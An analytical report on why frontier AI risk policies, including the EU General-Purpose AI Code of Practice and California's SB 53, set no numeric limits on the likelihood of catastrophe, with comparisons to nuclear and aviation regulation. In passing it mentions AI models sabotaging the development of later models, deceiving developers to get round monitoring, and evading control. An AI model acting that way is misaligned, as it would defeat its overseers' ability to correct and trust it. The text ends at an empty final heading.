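# The absence of numeric likelihood limits in frontier AI risk policies

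## What a numeric likelihood limit is, and where other industries use one

Companies that develop frontier models, the most capable AI models, publish policies (usually called frameworks) on how they will assess and limit severe risks from these models. The risks include attacks on critical infrastructure, biological weapons made with a model's help, and loss of human control over AI systems. Governments in Europe and the United States have also written rules on these risks. Many of these policies and rules include a promise to keep risk "acceptable" or "tolerable", which implies that some risk will remain and that somebody has to decide how much.

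A numeric likelihood limit is a maximum probability, frequency or expected loss that an organisation says it will accept, for example "less than 1 in 10,000 a year". Regulators of nuclear power and aviation have used such limits for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reported that frontier AI companies "do not appear to have clear limits" for the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. A footnote mentions one possible exception, Google's 2018 promise to proceed only where benefits "substantially outweigh the risks", but describes it as very vague. Developers and governments have written many more policies since then, so the finding needs to be rechecked against each document.

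### Definitions

Koessler and colleagues define risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. If a model might help a criminal group shut down a power grid, its developer can make at least five different statements about that danger. Several of them include numbers, but only one of the five sets a limit on the risk.

A severity threshold sets how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic, such as a billion dollars of damage or a certain number of deaths. It does not limit how often such harms may happen.

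A capability threshold describes what a model can do at the point where the developer has to add safeguards or carry out further review. For the power grid, it might be the ability to find and exploit flaws in control software without expert help. Such thresholds are now the usual tool. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, described them in its issue brief *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) as the most common type for biological risks, because developers can measure what a model does more easily than they can estimate the harm that will follow. The Forum also acknowledged that every threshold it examined relies on a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", which developers must use their own judgement to interpret. Amazon's threshold, for instance, is "material uplift" that would enable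 a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm and seldom asked how likely that harm was.

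A safeguard performance target is a measurable level that a protection must reach. A developer might require that no more than 1 in 100 jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) succeed. This is the easiest of the five to mistake for a limit on risk because it is a probability, but it covers only the chance that one attempt gets past the safeguard. At a 1 in 100 success rate, the developer should expect one success every two years from 50 attempts a year, and 500 a year from 50,000 attempts. The target also doesn't show how many of those successes would end in a blackout.

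A risk estimate is a judgement of how likely and how severe a harm is, for example that a model gives a particular group a 0.3% chance of shutting down the grid this year. A company can publish a precise estimate without committing to any figure at which it would stop.

A numeric likelihood limit is the highest probability of a specified harm, or the largest increase in that probability, that a policy allows. Koessler and colleagues offer a template in which the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. They call this a risk threshold, but they also use that term for limits stated in words, such as proceeding only if the risk is "low". A company that has already built a model has strong reasons to find its risk acceptable, and a limit written down beforehand makes that harder.

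A limit can also be applied indirectly, through a capability threshold. Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first define the risk it will accept, then build a risk model that maps how an AI model's abilities could lead to actual harm. The company uses the risk model to work out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and makes that level its capability threshold. Staff would routinely test for capabilities and rarely work with probabilities. A capability threshold could therefore be derived from a numeric limit, but someone reading only the threshold couldn't tell.

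### What a severity threshold leaves open

Suppose a developer says that it will guard against catastrophes and defines a catastrophe as an event causing $1 billion in damage. The expected annual loss is the probability of the event in a year multiplied by the damage:

- With a limit of 1% a year, the developer accepts an expected loss of 0.01 × $1 billion, or $10 million a year.
- With a limit of one in a million a year, it accepts 0.000001 × $1 billion, or $1,000 a year.

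The second developer is ten thousand times stricter than the first, but both could publish the same $1 billion severity figure, so that figure alone does not show how much risk either accepts.

This calculation is simpler than any real case would be. A severity threshold is normally a floor, so events far above $1 billion also count as catastrophes, and the 1% limit would allow an expected loss of $500 million a year from a $50 billion event. A single pair of severity and likelihood numbers is therefore often not enough. According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators who limit the risk of deaths more commonly set several pairs, which can be drawn as a curve of frequency against number of deaths.

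Whoever sets a limit also needs to specify whether it applies to each model, each company or the whole industry. If ten companies each ran an independent 1% annual risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be about 9.6%.

### Nuclear power, aviation and the British bounds

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) works under a statute that requires "adequate protection" of the public but does not define the phrase. At first, engineers could not express it as a probability. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history the NRC published in August 2025, there was no method for calculating the safety of light-water reactors, the type that American utilities run, until 1975. Before then, regulators judged plants against certain hypothetical accidents, using pessimistic assumptions. Even so, regulatory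 staff suggested in 1973 that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the agency's expert advisory committee pressed for quantitative goals but admitted that engineering judgement would often remain the main or only basis for a decision.

The Commission issued its final safety goals in 1986. It stated the goals in words (individuals should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health") and set two numerical objectives for judging whether plants meet them. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. NRC staff (1998) explained that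 both are annual averages. If other accidents killed one person in 2,000 each year, the first objective would limit the risk to one in 2 million per year.

People outside the agency more often quote its benchmark for core damage, which is less than 1 in 10,000 per year of reactor operation. Core damage means, roughly, a loss of cooling bad enough to wreck the reactor core. It can lead to public harm, but need not if the containment building holds. The Commission included a figure of this size for core melts in a trial policy in 1983, dropped it from the final policy in 1986, and in 1990 called it "a very useful subsidiary benchmark". If a hundred reactors each had exactly this frequency of core damage, they would have one such accident per century, on average.

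The NRC's safety goals are not binding on operators. The 1986 policy "was not a regulation", as NRC staff later put it. In 1990 the Commission told its staff that the subsidiary figures were "not to be imposed as requirements", and that risk calculations were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. Operators have to comply with the NRC's detailed regulations, and the agency uses the safety goals to help judge whether those regulations are good enough. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a comparison of several industries by Behrens and Özcan for the International Center for Future Generations, contradicts this record when it says that the NRC requires operators to show that they are below 1 in 10,000.

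In practice, the NRC staff apply the number mostly to their own proposals. If they want to impose a new requirement on existing plants, beyond what is needed for adequate protection, they must show that it would substantially increase safety. For reactors, they usually start by estimating how much it would reduce the frequency of core damage. A reduction of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year or more counts as clearly substantial, and the staff can then compare costs with benefits.

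The benchmark may soon carry more legal weight. The agency has put a large revision of its rules out for public comment. Under the revision, assessments of changes to a plant could use risk figures directly, according to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). A change would have to add less than 1 in 2 million per reactor-year to the frequency of core damage, and the total frequency would have to stay below 1 in 10,000. A separate limit of 1 in 100,000 would apply to large early releases of radioactive material. The committee explained that earlier versions of the rule left out such numbers because of a lack of experience with risk assessment. The revision was still a proposal in July 2026.

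Koessler and colleagues, citing a 1988 document from the US Federal Aviation Administration, give aviation's limit as one in a billion per flight-hour for failure conditions that "would prevent continued safe flight and landing". On an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year, a failure condition right at the limit would have an annual probability of 3 in a million. They phrase the limit as a "should" and list it among figures that regulators "mandate or recommend", without saying which of the two applies, so it is safer to treat it as an official standard than as a statutory limit.

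British regulators use an upper and a lower bound. According to Koessler and colleagues, the Office for Nuclear Regulation treats a risk of death to a member of the public as "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle that goes back to the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. The usual test, which Koessler and colleagues take from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, is that an operator has done enough once the cost of any further measure would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. The operator of a plant at 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the upper bound, may therefore still have to spend money on making it safer. Behrens and Özcan consider the numbers less important in Britain than the argument around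 them. Each operator submits a safety case, a structured argument that it has found the hazards and reduced them far enough, and the regulator judges every facility individually.

None of these figures automatically decides whether something is allowed, and the American core-damage benchmark has never been a condition of a licence. But they give regulators and the public a definite number to compare an estimate with. Who chose the figures also matters. Behrens and Özcan found that in the industries they compared, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk and companies must show that their products meet it.

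### "Intolerable" risk in the Seoul commitments

For frontier AI, governments left the choice of threshold to the companies. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The full text is in AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents, under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

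Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, setting out the thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. It also promised to explain how it had set them, give examples of intolerable situations, and check how close its models were to the thresholds. It would develop or deploy a model further only if it judged that the risk left after safeguards would stay below the thresholds. In the extreme case, as the UK government stressed in its press release, a company that could not keep the risk below the thresholds would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

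That language is strong, but a company could satisfy it without stating a probability. The definition of thresholds in the AGORA text lets companies base them on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which they deploy a model, "and/or other relevant risk factors". The definition's only requirement for precision is that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". As the summit closed, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes those thresholds in terms of when a model's capabilities could pose "severe risks".

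With that much latitude, a framework can be full of thresholds and figures and still contain no limit on likelihood. Four questions bring out what is in any given policy or law:

1. Is there a number for severity, such as a count of deaths or a sum of damage?
2. Is there a number that limits likelihood, whether as a probability, a frequency or an expected loss? If so, it needs a unit (per year, per model, per company), and it matters whether the organisation has bound itself to the figure or only offers it as an illustration.
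3. Has the organisation published estimates of how likely the harm is, in the policy itself or in later reports on particular models?
4. What does it use in place of a numeric limit? It may rely on a capability threshold, on a target for its safeguards, on a comparison with the risk that rival models already pose, or on the judgement of its own executives.

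## The EU Code of Practice: numbers permitted but not required

In Europe, limiting these risks is a legal duty as well as a voluntary promise. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that stem from the models' capabilities. The Act defines risk by both the probability and the severity of harm, so the detailed rules could set a limit on each.

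Those detailed rules are in a code of practice. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), and the Commission received the final version on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* states that the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed the code as adequate for this. OpenAI has written a separate document to meet the code, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, uses the code as a standard when it rates developers.

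In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the safety and security chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues covers four risks that every signatory has to address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people. The definitions use phrases such as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" and include no number of deaths or sum of damage. A single death does trigger a duty to report an incident within ten days, but the chapter doesn't use it as a severity threshold.

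### From the estimate to the decision

A signatory starts by identifying the risks from its model and writing scenarios of how each could come about. It then gathers evidence, tests the model and works out the pathways that could lead to harm. At that point Measure 3.4 requires it to "estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each risk. The estimate may be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", and Samwald and colleagues give three examples:

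- a qualitative score, such as "moderate" or "critical";
- a qualitative matrix, such as "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high";
- a quantitative matrix, which pairs a percentage range with a range of damage in euros. The code prints this one with letters where the figures would go: "X-Y%" and "X-Y EUR damage".

The choice of format matters because one reader may take "unlikely" to mean 1 in 10 and another 1 in 10,000, a thousandfold difference in expected loss. A single score such as "moderate" is vaguer because it combines probability and severity, so a rare disaster could get the same score as a frequent but modest harm. Only the third format gives figures, and those would be estimates of risk, not limits on it.

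Signatories must use estimation methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology. The current text makes it hard to argue that this requirement will oblige developers to produce numbers once researchers can calculate them credibly, because the same measure lists a one-word score as an adequate format.

Measure 4.1 governs what the developer does with the estimate. For each risk, the developer must define measurable "systemic risk tiers" based on model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The developer "may additionally incorporate" the model's behavioural tendencies, risk estimates or other metrics. It must then describe how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and justify why using them this way ensures that the risks are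 acceptable.

The Code requires capability tiers for the four listed risks. For any other risk, a developer may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. A developer therefore could not base its bioweapons policy solely on a numeric likelihood limit, such as "no more than 1 in 100,000 a year", but it could use such a limit in addition to capability tiers.

The developer must also apply a safety margin that allows for improvements in the model after testing, tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, and safeguards that people bypass. The code requires an "appropriate" margin but specifies neither a size nor a unit. A bridge engineer can express a margin as the gap between the expected load and the load at which the bridge fails, since both are in the same unit. A developer using capability tiers would most naturally express the margin in test scores, for example by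 treating a model as having reached a tier once it scores within five points of it. Converting those five points into a change in the probability of an attack would require a separate risk model.

The duty to judge the *overall* systemic risk is probably the hardest to carry out with verbal ratings. A developer can combine the probabilities of independent risks into one figure, but has no equivalent way to combine one "moderate" with three "lows".

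Under Measure 4.2, the developer may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it has to take appropriate measures first, which can mean withholding, restricting or recalling the model, adding safeguards and then repeating the whole assessment. This rule applies both before and after release. The developer decides whether the risks are acceptable. It has to disclose whether outsiders such as governments influence the decision, but it doesn't need their consent. In nuclear power, by contrast, the regulator chose the benchmark.

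Measure 7.2 requires the developer to explain its decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must include "a detailed justification" for why the risks are acceptable, with details of the safety margins. It must also state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and how the developer reached its decision.

### What has to be measurable

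In Measure 4.1, "measurable" describes the tiers and does not require developers to measure risk. A tier is measurable if testers can establish whether a model has reached it, for example by checking whether the model solves a given share of problems in a test. Such a test does not measure how often someone will use the ability to cause harm.

The glossary comes closer to linking tiers with risk, describing them as corresponding to "a certain level of systemic risk stemming from a model". A developer could take this literally and state the annual probability of a catastrophe for each tier. Koessler and colleagues similarly proposed that companies derive capability thresholds from a limit set beforehand. But Measure 4.1 doesn't require the developer to state the level, and the glossary has no entry for "acceptable". It defines acceptance criteria as the criteria that signatories use to decide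 whether risks are acceptable, which is circular.

To see how little this demands in the way of probabilities, take an imaginary developer that is assessing the risk of biological weapons:

1. It asks a panel of biologists for an estimate. They settle on "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", which is one of the formats in Measure 3.4.
2. It defines three tiers. A model is in Tier 1 if it answers fewer than 60% of a set of expert questions on laboratory problems, and in Tier 2 if it answers 60% or more. It reaches Tier 3 if novices who use it can complete a demanding laboratory procedure in a controlled trial. The new model is in Tier 2.
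3. It adopts an acceptance criterion. A Tier 2 model is acceptable if outside testers fail to find a general way round its safeguards in 200 hours of trying. A Tier 3 model is not acceptable until the company has stronger safeguards.
4. As a safety margin, it treats a score of 55% as if it were 60%.
5. It justifies the scheme by arguing that novices with a Tier 2 model would still fail in the laboratory, and that the safeguards block most of the help they might get.
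6. It releases the model and sends the AI Office a report that covers all of this.

The developer has supplied something for every step from Measure 3.4 to Measure 7.2. The figures in its report are all about test scores or testing time. The AI Office could object that the justification is too weak or that 200 hours of testing is too short, but nothing in those measures requires the developer to state a probability.

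The code also allows a developer to treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if the developer foresees no materially different scenarios for harm, the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and there is no other reason to think its risk is materially greater. A model that was on the market before the chapter was published can serve as the reference if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. The developer can then accept whatever level of risk the older model had, without anyone having put a number on it.

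### Probabilities for dates

Measure 1.1 does mention probabilities, but for forecasting timelines. Each signatory must estimate in its framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. These estimates "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions", and the signatory must give its assumptions and uncertainties. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a template framework based mainly on the code, with separate headings for these timelines and for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

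A developer might write that it estimates a 30% chance of reaching its next biological tier within a year. This would be useful because it shows how soon the company needs better safeguards. But it is a forecast of a capability, and it would be the same whether the company expected that capability to lead to an attack once a decade or once in a million years.

### How the text changed between November 2024 and July 2025

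The chairs of the working groups, among them Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert, Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio, issued three drafts for comment before the final version, and the rules on tiers changed each time. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) appeared in November 2024. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* followed on 19 December, according to the European Commission, and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) on 11 March 2025, according to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

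| Version | What developers could base tiers on | Tier they had to include |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | The severity of dangerous capabilities, tendencies and other sources of risk | One at which the risk would be "intolerable" without safeguards |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm, or scale and type of use, among other options | An "unacceptable" tier for every risk identified |
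| Third draft, March 2025 | Capabilities, tendencies, harmful outcomes or scenarios, expected harm, or quantitative estimates of risk | An "unacceptable" tier for each risk on a selected list |
| Final text, July 2025 | Capabilities, with tendencies, risk estimates and other metrics as optional additions | One that the model has not reached |

None of these provisions required a numeric likelihood limit, but the drafters removed the option of defining a tier solely by one. Under the third draft, a company could have defined its unacceptable tier for cyberattacks purely as an expected loss above a certain sum per year, whereas the final text requires it to start from capabilities. The drafters also dropped the label "unacceptable". A signatory still has to explain how it uses its tiers to judge acceptability, but Measure 4.1 no longer requires it to identify the tier at which the risk becomes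 too high.

The third draft included two sample tiers to illustrate structure, but the drafters did not endorse their content. Under the cyber offence tier, risk became unacceptable when a model could fully automate attacks at the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, for no more than human experts would cost. Under the loss of control tier, it became unacceptable when a model sabotaged the development of later models. Neither tier included a probability, although the draft allowed it.

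The drafters came closest to a likelihood limit in their statement of principles. In the first and second drafts, they suggested that the code could set several performance indicators for a severe risk, so that a company would have to either act on the risk or "robustly demonstrate an extremely rare likelihood of severe risk eventuating". They never put a figure on "extremely rare", and the phrase described how they might write the rules rather than setting a rule. They dropped both the phrase and the performance indicators in the third draft. They explained that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead of using indicators, and gave no separate reason for cutting the phrase.

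Some of those indicators were numeric, which shows that the drafters had no general objection to putting numeric targets in the code. In the second draft, they proposed that 80% of the evaluations used for the highest risk tier be state of the art, that large companies spend 10% of their research hours on exploratory safety work, and that 100% of identified risks have an unacceptable tier. These are all targets for a company's procedures. A developer could have met every one of them and still accepted a high chance of catastrophe.

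The drafters did give a reason for one other deletion. The second draft stated that companies should, where possible, define tiers on "a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories", and that the choice of tiers should follow any guidance from the AI Office, including on the "unacceptable level of risk". The drafters removed the common scale from the third draft because it "contradicted the flexibility afforded to Signatories" to define tiers in different ways.

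A common scale was incompatible with letting each company choose its own unit, because tiers defined by expected deaths cannot be placed on the same scale as tiers defined by test scores. The drafters could have prescribed the unit, but in March 2025 they dropped the scale instead. Four months later, the final text did prescribe a unit by requiring every tier to be defined by capabilities, which made the drafters' reason for dropping the scale much weaker, but they did not restore it. A common scale of capabilities would not have specified the likelihood of harm, but outsiders could have used it to see which companies tolerate more capable models before adding safeguards.

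The drafters had previously wanted companies to forecast when a model would reach each risk tier, but they narrowed this to forecasts of dangerous capabilities. In their comments on the third draft, they attributed the change to feedback that outcomes such as "widespread economic damage" are harder to predict than capabilities. That feedback concerned forecasting dates, but it applies at least as strongly to estimating the probability of a catastrophe, and it may help explain why the final text is built on capabilities. It isn't a full explanation, because Measure 3.4 still requires an estimate of probability, so the drafters evidently thought that developers could make such estimates in some form.

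Even the requirement for forecasting dates became less numerical. The third draft required companies to state their forecasts "in quantitative terms where possible". In the final version, the estimates "may consist of" ranges or probability distributions.

In the first draft, the drafters asked for help with the central question, "What will those tiers of severity be?", and asked whether a standard or consensus was already forming. The final code leaves each company to define its own tiers. The chairs' closing statement, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, mentions "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but doesn't connect either to the tiers.

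### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

A developer may have calculated probabilities that outsiders never read. Under the code, the AI Office receives the full framework within five business days of the developer approving it, and the full report on each model by the time the model goes on the market. The developer can redact the report only where national security law requires it. The report has to include the risk estimates, in whatever format the developer chose. It also has to compare the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities.

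If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, it may send the full report up to 15 business days late, but the company must immediately supply an interim version with its reasons for proceeding and any material changes in the wider risk landscape. The interim version doesn't have to contain the risk estimates. For up to three weeks after a release, the AI Office could therefore have the company's argument that the risk is acceptable without the estimates behind it.

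The public is entitled to much less. Measure 10.2 requires companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a model report must include "high-level descriptions" of the risk assessment results. A company that had given the AI Office an estimate of "0.1% to 0.5% a year" could presumably describe the risk to the public as "low". If a new model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model, the company doesn't have to publish a summary of its report.

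The same goes for limits. Acceptance criteria are part of the framework, so a developer that had adopted a numeric likelihood limit would have to disclose it to the AI Office. Measure 10.2 doesn't list what the published summary of a framework must contain. If no number appears in a developer's public documents, that is good evidence that the developer hasn't publicly committed to one, but weaker evidence that it has none internally.

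### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's rules on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office's power to enforce them began in August 2026 for new models and begins in August 2027 for models already on the market, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by Malta's data protection authority (IDPC).

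The AI Office might be able to press for numbers without rewriting the code. Under one of the code's recitals, companies should interpret the chapter "in conjunction and in accordance with any AI Office guidance" on the Act. Guidance could advise signatories to state what level of risk each of their tiers corresponds to, building on the glossary's definition. It could also explain what counts as a "detailed justification" under Measure 7.2, and whether a probability of "unlikely" is enough when the harm is a pandemic. Guidance that required figures would be harder to defend, because Measure 3.4 expressly allows qualitative estimates.

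The AI Office's ability to examine such judgements also depends on its staff. In their statement, the chairs supported a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and complained that nobody there was assigned to follow frontier developments. They expected the systemic-risk rules to cover only 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the compute threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. They also recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, "such as every 2 years", which would make mid-2027 the first opportunity to reconsider the acceptance criteria.

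## American statutes and federal guidance: a number for deaths, a word for likelihood

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets a figure for how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic, which the EU code does not. The act was signed on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million.

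According to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes:

- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people;
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user. The statute requires both the conduct and the scale of harm, although a summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the three kinds of conduct alongside mass casualties as if any one of them were enough.

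The threshold applies only to harm from a single incident, so a model that stole $10 million on each of 200 unconnected occasions would cause $2 billion in losses without reaching it. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage.

### "Foreseeable and material"

The act defines twelve terms, but not "foreseeable" or "material". Lawyers generally call a harm foreseeable if a reasonable person could have anticipated it, and a fact material if it is important enough to affect a decision. Neither word corresponds to a particular probability. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that its model will contribute to an attack that kills 1,000 people. One company might call that risk material because of the attack's size, while another might call it immaterial because it expects such an attack once in a thousand years.

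The phrase determines which risks the act covers but doesn't limit how much of a covered risk a developer may run. A developer that considers a danger too remote to be material can treat it as outside the definition. If the danger is material, the developer must describe how it manages the danger, but the act doesn't require the risk to be acceptable before release. The EU code does have that requirement, although the developer judges whether it is met.

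Other provisions of the act use different words for likelihood:

| Provision | Wording | Who applies it first |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of catastrophic risk | "foreseeable and material risk" | The developer |
| Incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring | "materially increased catastrophic risk" | The developer |
| Duty to alert an authority within 24 hours | "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury" | The developer |
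| Protection for employees who report a danger | "specific and substantial danger" | The employee, who needs reasonable cause |

From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the act's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so California could change which models and developers the act covers without revisiting that definition.

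### What a published framework must contain

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes how it approaches ten matters, including security, internal governance and the risks from its own use of its models. The company must describe how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". These are capability thresholds, and "could" means that harm need only be possible. The company chooses where to set them and may have one tier or several.

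The act requires a company to describe how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. This is the closest the act comes to an acceptance criterion. The act has no test of adequacy, so a framework could satisfy the requirement by naming a committee and explaining when it meets.

The company must review the framework every year and may change it at any time without anyone's approval. Within 30 days of a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification. A company could therefore weaken a promise it no longer wanted to keep, but it would have to do so publicly.

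Any probabilities that a company calculates may stay private. When it releases a new model, it publishes summaries of its risk assessments and their results, in whatever form it chooses. It also sends summaries of the risks from internal use of its models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the act exempts those summaries from California's public records law.

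### New York's 2025 bill and the federal framework

The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, was stricter than SB 53 because it would have made some level of risk unlawful in itself. The bill would have barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with critical harm defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The state has since amended the act, so the law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 may not match this wording.

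The Future of Privacy Forum also noted that the New York bill differed in requiring that harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The Forum describes this as a standard for liability, which connects a developer's conduct to a harm. If "probable" were instead read as a ceiling on risk, with its ordinary meaning of more likely than not, the ceiling would be far too high, since it would allow a developer to run a 40% chance of catastrophe.

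American courts have a rough method for deciding whether a risk is unreasonable. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). An owner is careless if B is less than P × L. For an AI developer, take a safeguard that costs $5 million a year and would halve the chance of a $1 billion accident:

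- If the safeguard cuts the annual probability from 2% to 1%, it prevents an expected loss of $10 million. The developer should buy it.
- If it cuts the probability from 0.02% to 0.01%, it prevents an expected loss of $100,000, and the developer can reasonably do without it.

The answer depends entirely on P, the probability of harm, so a court would have to get that figure from the parties' experts. Hand's formula also tests one precaution at a time and sets no limit on total risk. A developer that had adopted every safeguard worth its cost could still be running a 1% annual risk of catastrophe and be acting reasonably under this test. British nuclear regulators also compare costs and benefits, but they add an upper limit on risk.

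Federal guidance doesn't set a numeric likelihood limit either. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they incorporate national standards, and the obvious federal candidate is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary document that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. The framework does not prescribe risk tolerance, which NIST describes as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. NIST advises organisations to follow any tolerance that law or sector guidelines already set and, where there is none, to define a reasonable one themselves. It also advises them to stop development and deployment safely when catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage those risks sufficiently, but it attaches no probability to "present" or "sufficiently", so developers have to judge both themselves.

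### Judging a promise that has no figure

SB 53 gives those judgements some legal force. A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. How much this constrains a developer depends on what it promised in its framework.

Promises about procedure are the easiest to enforce. If a framework states that outside experts will test every new model before release, a court can ask for the test report and check its date. A promise tied to a capability threshold is harder to enforce, but it can still work if the framework clearly describes the threshold and names the safeguards that go with it. The first public dispute of this kind was about a category of capability, so neither side needed a probability to argue its case. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog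 group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own commitments, and therefore SB 53, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first to get that rating, and it disputes the claim.

A promise to keep risk "acceptable" is much harder to enforce than a numeric limit. Suppose a company's framework sets no other limit on risk. Before a release, its staff estimate in a memo that the model has a 1 in 500 chance per year of contributing to more than 50 deaths, and its executives release it anyway. If the framework had set a limit of 1 in 10,000, the Attorney General could use the memo to show that the risk was twenty times too high. Without that limit, the executives can answer that they considered the risk acceptable given the model's benefits. The state would then have to challenge the decision indirectly, for example by showing that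 nobody with authority made it, that the executives ignored evidence the framework required them to consider, or that they had rejected a smaller risk the year before.

With a numeric limit, the same company could still make more optimistic assumptions and arrive at 1 in 20,000, and the case would become a dispute over the estimate. But the state's experts could then challenge each assumption, which they can't do with the word "acceptable".

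SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that called a risk "low" could rely on this exception fairly easily, because "low" has no agreed meaning that anyone could use to show the statement was false.

An auditor would face the same difficulty as a court. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill required annual third-party audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers complied with "their own safety protocols". If a developer's protocol committed it to acceptable risk, the auditor could confirm that the right people had signed off on the right documents before release, but would have no basis for reporting that the risk had been too high. The enacted text omits the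 audits and instead requires a developer to describe its approach to using third parties and summarise how far they were involved with each new model.

### California's suit against OpenAI

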